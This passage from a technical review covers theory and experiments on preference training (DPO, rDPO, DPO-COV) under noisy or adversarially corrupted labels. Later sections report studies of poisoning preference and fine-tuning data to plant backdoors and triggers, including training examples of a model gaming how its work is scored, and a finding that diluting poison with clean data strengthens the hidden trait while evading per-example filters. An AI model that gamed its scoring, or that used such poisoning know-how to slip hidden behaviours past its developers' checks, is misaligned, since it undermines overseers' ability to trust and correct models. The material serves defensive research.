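### The estimation and suboptimality theorems

Chowdhury and colleagues prove how close the rDPO parameters θ̂ come to those of the optimal policy, θ*. Their clearest result is for log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a linear function of d fixed features, up to normalisation. It assumes that:

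- the true preferences follow Bradley-Terry, and the optimal policy belongs to the class;
- labels flip independently at a known rate ε below one half;
- the features are bounded, and the parameters have length at most B and sum to zero, which rules out different parameters that describe the same policy.

With probability at least 1 − δ over a dataset of N pairs,

$$\big\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\big\|_{\hat\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; \frac{C}{s\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; C'B\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

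The norm on the left weights errors more heavily in directions where the two answers in a pair often differ, as measured by the matrix Σ̂. The small constant λ handles directions in which the data barely vary. The constants C and C′ are absolute, and s is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the class allows.

The corrected loss is unbiased, so its average gradient at the true parameters is zero. On a finite dataset, the gradient there is only chance error, which scales as √(d/N)/(1 − 2ε). The loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction that the data cover, so its minimum cannot be far from a point where the gradient is small. The parameters must be bounded because the logistic loss flattens out at large margins. If margins can reach 4, s is about 0.018 and the error bound grows by a factor of 57. If they can reach 8, the factor is nearly 3,000.

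A second theorem converts this into a suboptimality gap. If true rewards are at most r_max,

$$r^*(\pi^*)-r^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; r_{\max}\sqrt{\kappa/2}\;\big\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\big\|_{\hat\Sigma+\lambda I}.$$

Here π* is the best policy under the KL penalty, and κ measures coverage by comparing how much the features vary under any candidate policy with how much they vary under the model that wrote the answers, in the direction where the comparison is worst. In general, the theorem requires λ to be at least of order √(d/N), which adds a term to the gap that shrinks only as N to the power −1/4, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. The faster 1/√N rate in the paper's abstract applies when the data vary in every feature direction. Work from 2025 improved on the general rate.

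Under that condition, rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach a given gap as DPO needs on clean labels. The factor is about 1.6 at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Im and Li's condition for ordinary DPO to learn the right direction contains the same factor, so rDPO does not reduce the number of noisy pairs needed for that. With enough data, however, rDPO also learns the correct strength of the preferences. The comparison is between two upper bounds, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not prove that DPO on noisy labels must do worse.

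The estimation theorem also covers neural networks, but its bound then includes a term for the network's curvature that does not shrink as N grows. The theorem therefore would not guarantee the right parameters even with unlimited data.

### Experiments with uniform flips

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue IMDb film reviews from the first 20 tokens. The aim was a positive review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, took 10,000 of them, flipped 40% of the labels and trained on the result. After 1,000 steps the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO.

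DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99, so rDPO appears to have recovered all the performance lost to label noise. By the theorem, 10,000 pairs at 40% flips are equivalent to only 400 clean ones. Evidently 400 would have been enough for this task, which makes it a poor test of how much noise hurts performance. The baselines were also unstable, with DPO scoring 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600. The learning rate was 0.001, a thousand times the current default in Hugging Face's library, and this may have hurt DPO more than a lower rate would have.

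Smoothing did better in a second version, where the same three losses were used to train a reward model and the policy was then trained with reinforcement learning. The mean reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with the smoothed loss and 0.94 with the corrected loss.

The other experiment used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues without adding noise. Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and then used 0.1 for cDPO too. They measured how much training raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers. With GPT-2 Large, the gain was 24.3% for rDPO, 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for cDPO. With Llama-2-7B, the gains were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%, respectively. The ranking is the same for both models, but rDPO's lead over DPO is narrow on GPT-2 Large, and only rDPO had a setting tuned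 on test data.

Luo and colleagues ran a more informative test in October 2026, setting the flip rate in both corrected losses to its true value. The test was part of the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment whose DPO results appear in the previous section.

| Win rate against DPO on unflipped labels | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
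| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

A score of 50% would match training on unflipped labels, so rDPO recovered most of the performance lost to flipped labels at a 10% flip rate, over half at 20% and about a third at 30%. The theorem predicts a pattern like this because flips reduce the effective amount of data. The 19,852 pairs are equivalent to about 12,700 clean pairs at a 10% flip rate, but only about 3,200 at 30%.

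The cDPO results also fit the algebra. At actual flip rates of 10% and 20%, cDPO should behave like DPO at 18% and 32%. Its win rates are slightly higher than DPO's curve suggests for those rates, which makes sense because smoothing spreads the second round of flips evenly over the pairs instead of reversing some of them at random.

### Choosing the flip rate

rDPO requires a value for ε, and outside experiments and privacy mechanisms nobody knows the true one. Suppose the true rate is ε and the learner assumes ε′. With unlimited data, the preference that rDPO learns for a pair is

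$$\sigma(m) = \frac12 + \Big(P-\frac12\Big)\,\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon'}.$$

If the flip rate is uncertain, it is safer to guess low. Assuming too low a rate leaves part of the shrinkage in place. With 20% flips and an assumed rate of 10%, a 90% preference is estimated as 80%, which is still closer than DPO's 74%. Assuming too high a rate exaggerates preferences. With 10% flips and an assumed rate of 20%, a 70% preference is estimated as 77%, and for any preference above 87.5% the formula gives a probability greater than 1. No margin can produce such a probability, so the loss drives the margin upwards without limit. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flips, an rDPO fit that assumed some noise had a relative error of 0.445, compared with 0.162 for DPO. The exact noisy likelihood, also with an assumed positive rate, had an error of 0.311.

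Held-out accuracy, which Chowdhury and colleagues used to tune ε, is a weak guide to its value. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model favours, but the simulations of Luo and colleagues showed that a uniform correction mainly changes how strongly the model favours it. Held-out DPO loss on noisy labels is misleading because it is lowest for a model that reproduces the noise. Hugging Face describes 0.1 as a typical value recommended by the rDPO paper, but that number comes from the search on the helpful-harmless data and is not a general estimate of annotation error.

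A better method is to recheck a sample of labels, using only clear-cut pairs. On close pairs, Bradley-Terry already allows for honest labels that favour the worse answer, so counting those as flips would make the estimated flip rate too high, which is the dangerous direction. If 400 rechecked pairs show 20% flips, the standard error is 2 percentage points, and an estimate one standard error too high inflates the learned preferences by 7%. If they show 40% flips, the standard error is about 2.4 points, and an estimate one standard error too high inflates them by about a third.

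### When the rate differs between pairs

Even with the correct average flip rate, rDPO can be less accurate than DPO if some kinds of pair flip more often than others. Suppose 80% of pairs have a flip rate of 5% and the remaining 20%, perhaps those with very long answers, have a rate of 80%. rDPO applies the average rate, 20%, to every pair. Where the true preference is 70%, rDPO learns 80% on the reliable pairs and 30% on the unreliable ones. DPO learns 68% and 38%, which is closer to the truth in both groups. rDPO's errors are larger because dividing by 1 − 2ε amplifies the majority in the labels, even when that majority is wrong.

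Xu and colleagues tested rDPO on flips of this kind. They scored each pair with a logistic model of its features and reversed every label whose score passed a threshold, so the errors fell on particular kinds of pair. They then measured how often the trained model favoured the better answer on clean test pairs. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which the preferred answers are much easier to recognise.

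| Accuracy of Pythia-1B by share of labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| UltraFeedback, rDPO | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| HH_Golden, DPO | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| HH_Golden, rDPO | 96.7% | 87.8% | 73.7% | 56.8% |

rDPO's advantage over DPO shrinks as the share of reversed labels grows, and at 40% rDPO does worse than DPO on both datasets. On larger models at 40%, the two are about level, with rDPO one point lower on Llama-3.1-8B and one point higher on Mistral-7B. The win rates from the same experiment are too erratic to show which method is better. On UltraFeedback, for example, DPO's win rate rose from 56% to 65% as the share of reversed labels went from 20% to 30%.

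Xu and colleagues replace the single flip rate with a separate rate for each pair. They predict these rates with a small logistic regression on features such as answer length, and train with the exact noisy likelihood. On UltraFeedback, their method kept an accuracy of about 70% even with 40% of labels reversed. This test favoured the method because the reversed labels came from the same type of logistic model that it fits. Their consistency theorem also assumes correct flip rates for individual pairs, which are harder to obtain than the single rate rDPO needs.

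## Labels chosen by an adversary: what can be guaranteed

Random flips average out, so with enough pairs rDPO can recover the true preferences at any known flip rate below one half. An adversary who has seen the data can instead put every wrong label where it does the most harm. Zhou and colleagues bounded the learner's suboptimality gap when such an attacker controls at most a fraction α of the labels. Their bound has two main terms, one that shrinks as the dataset grows and one that stays constant.

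### One regression problem behind RLHF and DPO

For RLHF, Zhou and colleagues assume a linear reward, w·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) lists the d features of an answer. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of preferring y₁ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(w\cdot z), \qquad z = \phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2).$$

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. Fitting a reward model means estimating w.

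DPO leads to the same problem if the policies are log-linear. The margin is then β(θ − θ_ref)·z, where θ and θ_ref are the parameters of the model in training and the reference model. DPO therefore also estimates a vector, w = β(θ − θ_ref), and a bound on the error in w applies to both methods. The methods differ only in how much a given error reduces the reward.

To estimate w, Zhou and colleagues minimise the usual logistic loss over parameter vectors of bounded norm. If a privacy mechanism has flipped labels at a known rate, they add a correction equivalent to rDPO. Without privacy noise, the DPO version is ordinary DPO with bounded parameters. The guarantee comes from a closer analysis of existing methods, not from a new defence. Estimating w does not require knowing α.

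### A term that shrinks and a term that does not

With probability at least 1 − δ over a dataset of N pairs,

$$\|\hat w-w\|_{\hat\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; \frac{C}{s}\left[\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\,\right]+CB\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

The norm and the smallest logistic slope s (γ in the paper) are the same as in the rDPO theorem, and C is an unspecified constant. B is an upper bound on the length of w, and ε is the flip rate of the privacy mechanism, or zero if there is none.

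If α is zero, the theorem covers only random flips, and it improves the guarantee for rDPO without changing the algorithm. A proof has to extend from the pairs in the dataset to all the pairs that could have been drawn, and λ compensates for directions in which the sample is unrepresentative. Chowdhury and colleagues needed a λ of order √(d/N), and because their bound depends on √λ, it shrinks only as N^(−1/4). Zhou and colleagues use the ratio between the variation in the sample and the variation in the population. In directions where answers hardly vary, the sampling error is small too, so a λ of about d/N is enough and the rate improves to N^(−1/2). Halving the gap then takes four times as much data instead of sixteen times as much.

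The √α term does not depend on N, because the number of labels the attacker can set grows in proportion to the dataset. On honest labels, the gradient of the loss at the true parameters is only chance error, which averages out. Each tampered label can shift that gradient by at most 1/N, but the attacker controls αN labels and can make them all shift it in the same direction, for a total shift of up to α.

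The square root appears because the attacker can concentrate on a rare topic. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pairs concern one drug and α is 1%. The attacker can set all ten labels, and then no method can learn the true preference about the drug from this dataset. With 100,000 pairs, about 1,000 would concern the drug, and the attacker could set all of those too. The norm multiplies the squared error on this topic by its share of the data, 1%, so the error is multiplied by √0.01, or 0.1.

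Uniform coverage rules out such rare topics. It requires the feature differences z to vary by at least some amount ξ in every direction. For RLHF, the gap is then at most

$$\frac{C}{s\,\xi}\left[\alpha+\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\,\right],$$

so the corruption term scales with α instead of √α. This is less of an improvement than it looks, because ξ can never exceed 1/d when the feature differences have length at most 1. Even with the best possible coverage, the corruption term is of order αd, compared with √(αd) in the general bound. The version for uniform coverage is therefore tighter only if α is below about 1/d, which for 4,096 features means fewer than one bad label in 4,096.

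The general bound also shows roughly when to stop collecting data. If we ignore constants and privacy noise, its two terms are equal when N = d/α, which is 100,000 pairs for 1,000 features and 1% corruption. Beyond this point, finding and removing bad labels lowers the bound more than adding pairs.

### Coverage of one policy or of all

An error in w reduces the reward more if the learned policy relies on answers that are rare in the data. Pessimistic RLHF guards against this by computing a range of plausible rewards for each policy and judging the policy by the bottom of that range. Suppose that answer A is common in the data and has an estimated reward of 2, accurate to within 0.2. Answer B is rare, and a few tampered labels have raised its estimated reward to 3, accurate only to within 4. A method that compares only the estimates picks B, whose true reward may be as low as −1. A pessimistic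 method compares the lower bounds, 1.8 and −1, and picks A.

Choosing the policy with the highest pessimistic score limits how much worse it can be than any comparison policy. The chosen policy's true reward is at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the comparison policy's pessimistic score. The comparison policy's score is below its own true reward by at most twice its margin of error. The data therefore need to cover only the comparison policy, and the bound is small if they cover even one good policy well.

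DPO has no such step. It uses its estimate of w as is for every answer, so its bound depends on the coverage of the worst-covered policy in the class, which is often much poorer. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Song and others showing that standard DPO cannot avoid this dependence. An attacker benefits because a few labels can make a rarely sampled answer look excellent.

Pessimism requires the learner to know the constant C and set an upper bound on α, because the width of the plausible range includes the √α term. If the bound is too low, the guarantee fails. If it is too high, the method may stay close to the reference policy because no other policy looks safe.

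### What the bound says about 1% corruption

Suppose the rewards of two answers to a prompt differ by at most 3. The slope s of the logistic function at 3 is 0.045, so 1/s is about 22. With α at 1%, √α is 0.1 and the corruption term is 2.2 before multiplying by C and the coverage factor. No policy can have a gap larger than 3, so the bound is informative only if the product of C and the coverage factor is less than about 1.4. For pessimistic RLHF, the coverage factor includes √d, which is 64 for 4,096 features.

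Even if all the unknown factors equalled 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.3 would require α to be below 0.018%, or about one label in 5,400.

This upper bound is too loose to show whether 1% corruption is harmless or disastrous. But cutting α to a quarter of its value halves the corruption term, whatever the constants are.

It may also be possible to tighten some parts of the bound. Zhou and colleagues compare them with known lower bounds, including one for learning from recorded rewards. That lower bound also applies to learning from preferences, because preferences contain less information than rewards.

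| Part of the bound | Status |
|---|---|
| Corruption term proportional to α, with uniform coverage | Matches a proved lower bound in its dependence on α |
| Factor 1/ξ in that term | Conjectured to be optimal |
| √α without uniform coverage | Best known, but the proved lower bound is only of order α |
| Privacy factor 1/(1 − 2ε) on the shrinking term | Matches a proved lower bound |
| Extra privacy factor if tampering comes after the noise | Conjectured to be optimal with uniform coverage, perhaps improvable without it |
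| Factor 1/s | Present in nearly all such bounds, with no proof that it is necessary |

### Tampering before or after privacy noise

If epsilon_priv is 1, the privacy mechanism flips 27% of labels and 1/(1 − 2ε) is about 2.2. An attacker may act before the mechanism runs, for example as a dishonest annotator, or afterwards, by altering the stored labels.

If 800 of 1,000 labels on one comparison favour y₁ and an attacker can reverse 50, the damage depends on whether the attacker acts before or after the privacy mechanism. If the attacker acts first, 750 labels favour y₁. The mechanism's random flips reduce this to about 616, and correcting for the known flip rate brings the estimate back to 75%. If the mechanism acts first, about 639 of the noisy labels favour y₁, and the attacker cuts this to 589. The correction then magnifies the tampering along with the honest signal, and the estimate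 falls to 69%, so the same 50 reversals move it 2.2 times as far from the original 80%. In the general bound, the corruption term rises from √α to √α/(1 − 2ε) when the attacker acts second.

Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect outside the linear setting by training GPT-2 Large with rDPO on a synthetic set of 1,697 pairs about financial choices. With α at 10% and epsilon_priv = 1, the win rate against the starting model was 69.6% when tampering came first and 65.4% when it came second. With stronger privacy (epsilon_priv = 0.5), the win rates were 64.4% and 58.6%. Both differences have the sign expected from the theory, but the one at epsilon_priv = 1 is smaller than the spread between runs.

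The simulated attacker also chose labels at random, so the experiment did not test an attacker who targets particular labels. The order changed only how many labels were wrong, about 32% versus 34% in the first setting and 40% versus 44% in the second. In a separate run with privacy noise alone, rDPO won 59% of comparisons even when the mechanism flipped 47.5% of the labels. Under the rDPO theorem, training data with that much noise are equivalent to about four clean pairs, so much of that win rate probably did not come from the labels.

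### Forged answers and more general models

Real attackers may be able to write answers as well as label them. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) gave the first provable guarantees for RLHF on a corrupted fixed dataset, and it allows the attacker to change both answers and labels. Forged answers are harder to handle because their features can be extreme, so a single pair can strongly influence the fit. The method first filters out pairs with outlying features. It then fits the reward model to the share 1 − α of pairs with the highest likelihood under the current model, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. The learner has to supply α.

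Mandal and colleagues' bounds again depend on coverage. With uniform coverage, the gap scales almost in proportion to α. Under a weaker assumption, similar to the one Zhou and colleagues make for pessimistic RLHF, it scales as α^(1/4), and under a third assumption as √α. At 1% corruption, α^(1/4) is 0.32 and √α is 0.1. Zhou and colleagues have the better rate under the weaker assumption, but their guarantee covers only tampered labels. They also report an error in Mandal and colleagues' proof for uniform coverage and say the bound should include a factor of 1/s. Mandal and colleagues' July 2026 revision still states the bound without that factor, though they may be treating it as a constant.

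Trimming has no proven advantage when only labels are corrupted. For logistic regression with uniform coverage, the error is of order α log(1/α) in earlier work on trimmed likelihood and of order α for the plain likelihood fit of Zhou and colleagues. A label can only be 0 or 1, so each tampered label does limited damage even if it stays in the data.

All of these results assume linear rewards or log-linear policies. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to general policy classes with two changes to DPO. The first changes the margin. DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model by log u, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). SquareχPO uses u + log u instead, which penalises large moves much more heavily. This is a form of pessimism, so the bound requires coverage of only one policy, as in pessimistic RLHF.

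The second change replaces −log σ(m) with the squared error (1 − σ(m))², which never exceeds 1. Its gradient weight is 2σ(m)σ(−m)², which is 0.25 at a margin of zero but only 0.09 at −3, where DPO's weight is 0.95. A label with a large negative margin therefore has little effect on training. The drawback is that the model also learns slowly from correct labels with large negative margins.

The resulting bound again has one term that shrinks as 1/√N and another proportional to √α. For random flips at a known rate, it clearly improves on the rDPO theorem for neural networks, which left an error that no amount of data would remove. But its constants are no better, as it contains the factor e^{2R_max}, which is about 400 for rewards between 0 and 3. It also assumes the policy class contains the best policy for SquareχPO's own objective.

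The attacker in this theorem is weaker too. Each label independently has a chance α of being drawn from a distribution the attacker chooses. The attacker cannot choose which labels to corrupt, so it cannot deliberately corrupt all ten labels on a rare drug. On average, only 1% of them would be corrupted. Zhou and colleagues believe that the corruption term could be proportional to α in this setting, because corruption changes each label's probability by at most α, but they have not proved it.

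They also consider a trusted party who holds the raw data and protects privacy during training. This covers prompts and answers as well as labels, and the privacy factor falls to 1 + 1/√epsilon_priv. At epsilon_priv = 0.1 that is about 4, compared with 20 when each label is randomised separately. But the algorithm has to sample from a distribution over all candidate policies, so for now it only shows what is possible in principle.

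### Measured attacks on preference data

A small share of poisoned data can steer a model. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned pairs amounting to 1 to 5% of two widely used preference datasets. Models trained on the data mentioned a target chosen by the attacker and described it favourably or unfavourably, as intended. By comparison, in the Qwen experiment described earlier, flipping 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's win rate by only about 4 points. The guarantee of Zhou and colleagues covers only changes to labels, so it does not apply to this attack, which added whole pairs.

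*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models across eight scenarios and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the effect of the attack. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. A trigger is a word or other feature of the prompt that sets off the poisoned behaviour, and a model that shows the behaviour only when a trigger is present has a backdoor. The behaviour sometimes appeared with triggers that were absent from the training data.

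An attacker has to poison more of the preference data for some goals than for others. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a universal backdoor, one that works on any prompt. Steering what a model writes about one subject is a narrower task, which may be why Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded with a smaller share.

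*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) provides more recent results for DPO itself. Poisoning 10% of the training pairs made two models take the attacker's side more often on new prompts containing the trigger. The effect was weaker than the models' preferences on the training pairs suggested, because a model can rank the attacker's answer higher without often writing it. Both models still improved on the ordinary benchmark, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

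The theory has a similar limitation because the suboptimality gap is an average over all prompts. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a thousand and lowers the reward by 3 units each time, it adds only 0.003 to the average gap. Even a bound of 0.01 on the gap would allow this attack to succeed every time. A theorem would have to bound the loss of reward on the affected prompts themselves to rule it out.

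### Poison that works only when diluted

In all the bounds above, adding clean data lowers α and therefore the guaranteed limit on damage. However, Clarke and colleagues (Anthropic, Truthful AI and other institutions) found that clean data can also make poisoned data effective. They used supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers, rather than preference pairs.

In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the way its work was scored, always under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When 80% of the poisoned examples were replaced with ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt, it stayed at 4.5%.

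A harmless version of the experiment gave a larger effect. A model instructed to speak German wrote lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. After Clarke and colleagues mixed in 100,000 similar lists written for other users without the instruction, the second model answered that user in German 72% of the time. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the extra training does not explain the result.

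Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data do not show which of them goes with the hidden trait. Training makes the smallest change to the model that fits these examples, which is to link the trait to the task, so the trait does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. With illustrative constants, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises the share of the trait that reaches ordinary conversation from 3% to 76%.

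The clean examples improve coverage, in the sense used in the bounds. They separate two directions in the data that cannot be told apart from the poisoned examples alone, which helps the model learn the attacker's association just as it would help with an honest one. A developer therefore cannot show that a suspicious batch is safe by training on it alone and finding no change. A filter that reads examples one at a time also cannot recognise a number list as harmful, because nothing in the list is wrong.

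The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison, and it weakened or disappeared when general instructions or mathematics problems replaced that clean data. It also required a minimum amount of poison, about 500 lists in the German experiment with Qwen3-8B. The experiments covered only two small language models, trained on purpose-built data, and a small image classifier. No one has yet tested whether dilution strengthens poisoned preference pairs.

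Filtering has failed in less artificial settings too. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits that Gemini acquired from fine-tuning data written by another model. Two of the traits disappeared when a different model wrote the answers to a small set of prompts, but not when those prompts were deleted. Examining a dataset as a whole may work better. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) described a method that identified the hidden trait in a test collection of poisoned and clean datasets without a prior description of it.

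## DPO-COV: estimating the corruption in each pair

rDPO applies the same correction to every pair, whether or not its label looks wrong. A more targeted approach is to estimate, pair by pair, how far each label departs from what the rewards predict. DPO-COV, a method from 2025, combines such estimates with protection against two other faults of preference training. Its name stands for corruption, overoptimisation (trusting high reward estimates for answers unlike those in the data) and verbosity.

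### A shift for each label

DPO-COV takes its treatment of corruption from *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024). That paper assumes that a small, unknown minority of labels have an arbitrary shift ξ added to the difference in reward. The shift is positive if it favours the label the annotator gave.

The learner estimates the shifts and the model together. If shifts were free, they could explain every label and the model would learn nothing, so the loss charges a price λ per unit of shift:

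$$\min_{\xi}\;\; -\log\sigma(m+\xi) + \lambda\,|\xi|.$$

This λ is unrelated to the small constant in the earlier bounds. Because the penalty is on the absolute size of the shift and not its square, a small shift would often add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so the estimate for many pairs is exactly zero.

*Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) had used the same device for ordinary classification. One test used 62 tissue samples, nine of which were probably mislabelled according to biological evidence. The method gave non-zero shifts to seven of these nine and to no other samples. In simulations where 30% of one class had the wrong label, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 84.2%, and it did not reduce accuracy when all labels were correct.

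### The estimated shift is a cap on the gradient

For a fixed model, each shift has an exact solution. A negative shift would raise both terms of the loss, so only positive ones matter. For ξ > 0 the derivative is −σ(−m − ξ) + λ, which is zero when m + ξ = log((1 − λ)/λ). The best shift is therefore

$$\hat\xi = \max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - m\right) \qquad \text{for } 0<\lambda<1,$$

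and zero for any λ of 1 or more. Substituting it back leaves the DPO loss unchanged above the cut-off, log((1 − λ)/λ). Below the cut-off, the loss becomes a straight line with slope −λ:

$$-\log(1-\lambda) + \lambda\left(\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - m\right).$$

The gradient weight is then the smaller of σ(−m) and λ, so a programmer could leave out the shifts and cap the weight at λ.

The cap applies when the model gives the observed label a probability below 1 − λ. This threshold is 30% for λ = 0.7 (a margin of about −0.85) and 90% for λ = 0.1 (a margin of about 2.2).

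| Gradient weight | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| λ = 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

At λ = 0.7, the method works as described and limits only the pairs whose labels clearly conflict with the model's preferences. At λ = 0.1, it shifts every pair by 2.2 at the start of training, when all margins are zero. These shifts are hard to call estimates of corruption, because the method is treating every label as suspect before the model has learned anything.

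In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the model has margins of −3 on those and 3 on the rest. The wrong labels account for 83% of the gradient weight under DPO, compared with 79% under DPO-COV with λ = 0.7 and 35% with λ = 0.1. DPO-COV keeps a disputed label at its capped weight however negative the margin becomes, whereas the exact noisy likelihood and SquareχPO reduce the weight towards zero.

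### What the model learns from capped labels

A cap does not undo random flips. Suppose many labels compare the same two answers, and a share q > 1/2 favours y₁. Once the cap applies to the minority labels, they push the margin m down with total weight (1 − q)λ, while the majority labels push it up with total weight qσ(−m). The two balance when σ(−m) = λ(1 − q)/q, which gives the learned preferences below.

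| True preference for y₁ | Flip rate | DPO | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 93% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 92% | 99% |
| 60% | 20% | 56% | 56% | 92% |
| 90% | 20% | 74% | 75% | 96% |

With λ = 0.7, the result is almost the same as DPO's. With λ = 0.1, any majority becomes a preference of more than 90%, so the model learns which answer most people favour but not how strongly they favour it. The method suits datasets with a few badly wrong labels among many good ones, where the model can learn the right answer from the other pairs.

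A positive shift also doesn't show whether a label was reversed or chosen almost at random. Cho and colleagues address this in PLC-DPO by estimating separate probabilities that the label is correct, that it is reversed and that the pair is a tie. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) instead learns a function that sets each pair's weight.

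### Tests of the shifts on their own

Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts, without adding noise. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers to 800 prompts with answers from the model before preference training, and a win counted only if it held in both orders of presentation. On dialogue, the win rate was 64.1% with shifts and 59.9% with DPO. On summaries, it was 62.1% with shifts and 57.7% with DPO. Each gain is about 1.8 standard errors if we treat the two win rates being compared as independent, so neither is conclusive alone, but seeing a gain on both tasks strengthens the evidence.

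Filtering was the only competing method that beat the shifts on either task. It involved training a DPO model, discarding the pairs with low margins and training again, which took twice the compute. It reached 62.6% on summaries but 55.1% on dialogue, which is below plain DPO.

The trained models had non-zero shifts on 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that both datasets contain noisy labels. But the percentages depend on λ, since a lower λ would flag more pairs, so they are not independent estimates of the noise rate. Claude agreed less often with the flagged labels than with the others, so the shifts do seem to identify doubtful labels. However, Claude also judged the win rates, and a method that gives less weight to labels Claude disagrees with would score better even if those labels were correct.

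Bukharin and colleagues also tested simulated robots, training a reward model on comparisons of movements and then a policy on that reward. In the hardest version, they reversed the labels of the clearest comparisons. With 6.25% reversed, a four-legged robot reached 88% of the return possible with the true reward without shifts, and 92% with them. With 25% reversed, the figures fell to 21% without shifts and only 26% with them. These small gains may be partly due to tuning, because they chose settings by the return itself, and trying nine values of λ gave the shift method nine times as many settings to choose from.

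### Adding pessimism and a length penalty

For each pair, the full offline DPO-COV loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m'+\hat\xi)+\lambda\hat\xi-\beta\eta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x), \qquad m' = m+\omega\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big),$$

where |y| is the length of an answer and the shift now depends on m′ in place of m. An online version collects fresh comparisons during training.

The parameter ω sets the length penalty per token. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer and ω is 0.0005, m′ is 0.1 higher than m, which treats part of the label as already explained by length. At m = 0, this lowers the pair's gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.475. If the preferred answer were 200 tokens shorter, the weight would rise to 0.525.

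The last term, with strength η, is the pessimism. DPO uses only the difference between two answers, so training can lower the probability of both and move it to answers that nobody compared. DPO-COV guards against this by favouring rewards under which the best policy gains little over the preferred answers in the data. Leaving length aside, the algebra behind DPO gives the best policy's expected reward, after the KL penalty, as β log Z(x), and the reward of a preferred answer as β log(π_θ/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain, −β log(π_θ/π_ref). Adding η times this gain to the loss gives the last term, apart from a constant. In practice, pessimism means some extra training to imitate the preferred answers.

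### Theorem 1

The theorem for offline DPO-COV bounds a version of the suboptimality gap that also counts the length and KL penalties. It assumes that:

- labels follow Bradley-Terry apart from the shifts;
- all rewards lie between 0 and R;
- the set of candidate reward functions is convex and contains the true one;
- λ is between σ(R) and 1.

With a suitable η, the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over a dataset of N pairs:

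$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{(G^2+1)(3+e^{R})}{\sqrt N}\,\sqrt{\|\xi^*\|_1+5\log\frac{|\mathcal N_{1/N}|}{\delta}}.$$

The total corruption, ‖ξ*‖₁, is the sum of the sizes of all the true shifts. |𝒩₁/ₙ| is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate to within 1/N. G measures coverage, and because of the pessimism it involves only the best policy and the preferred answers, not every policy in the class. The prescribed η depends on the total corruption, which is unknown in practice.

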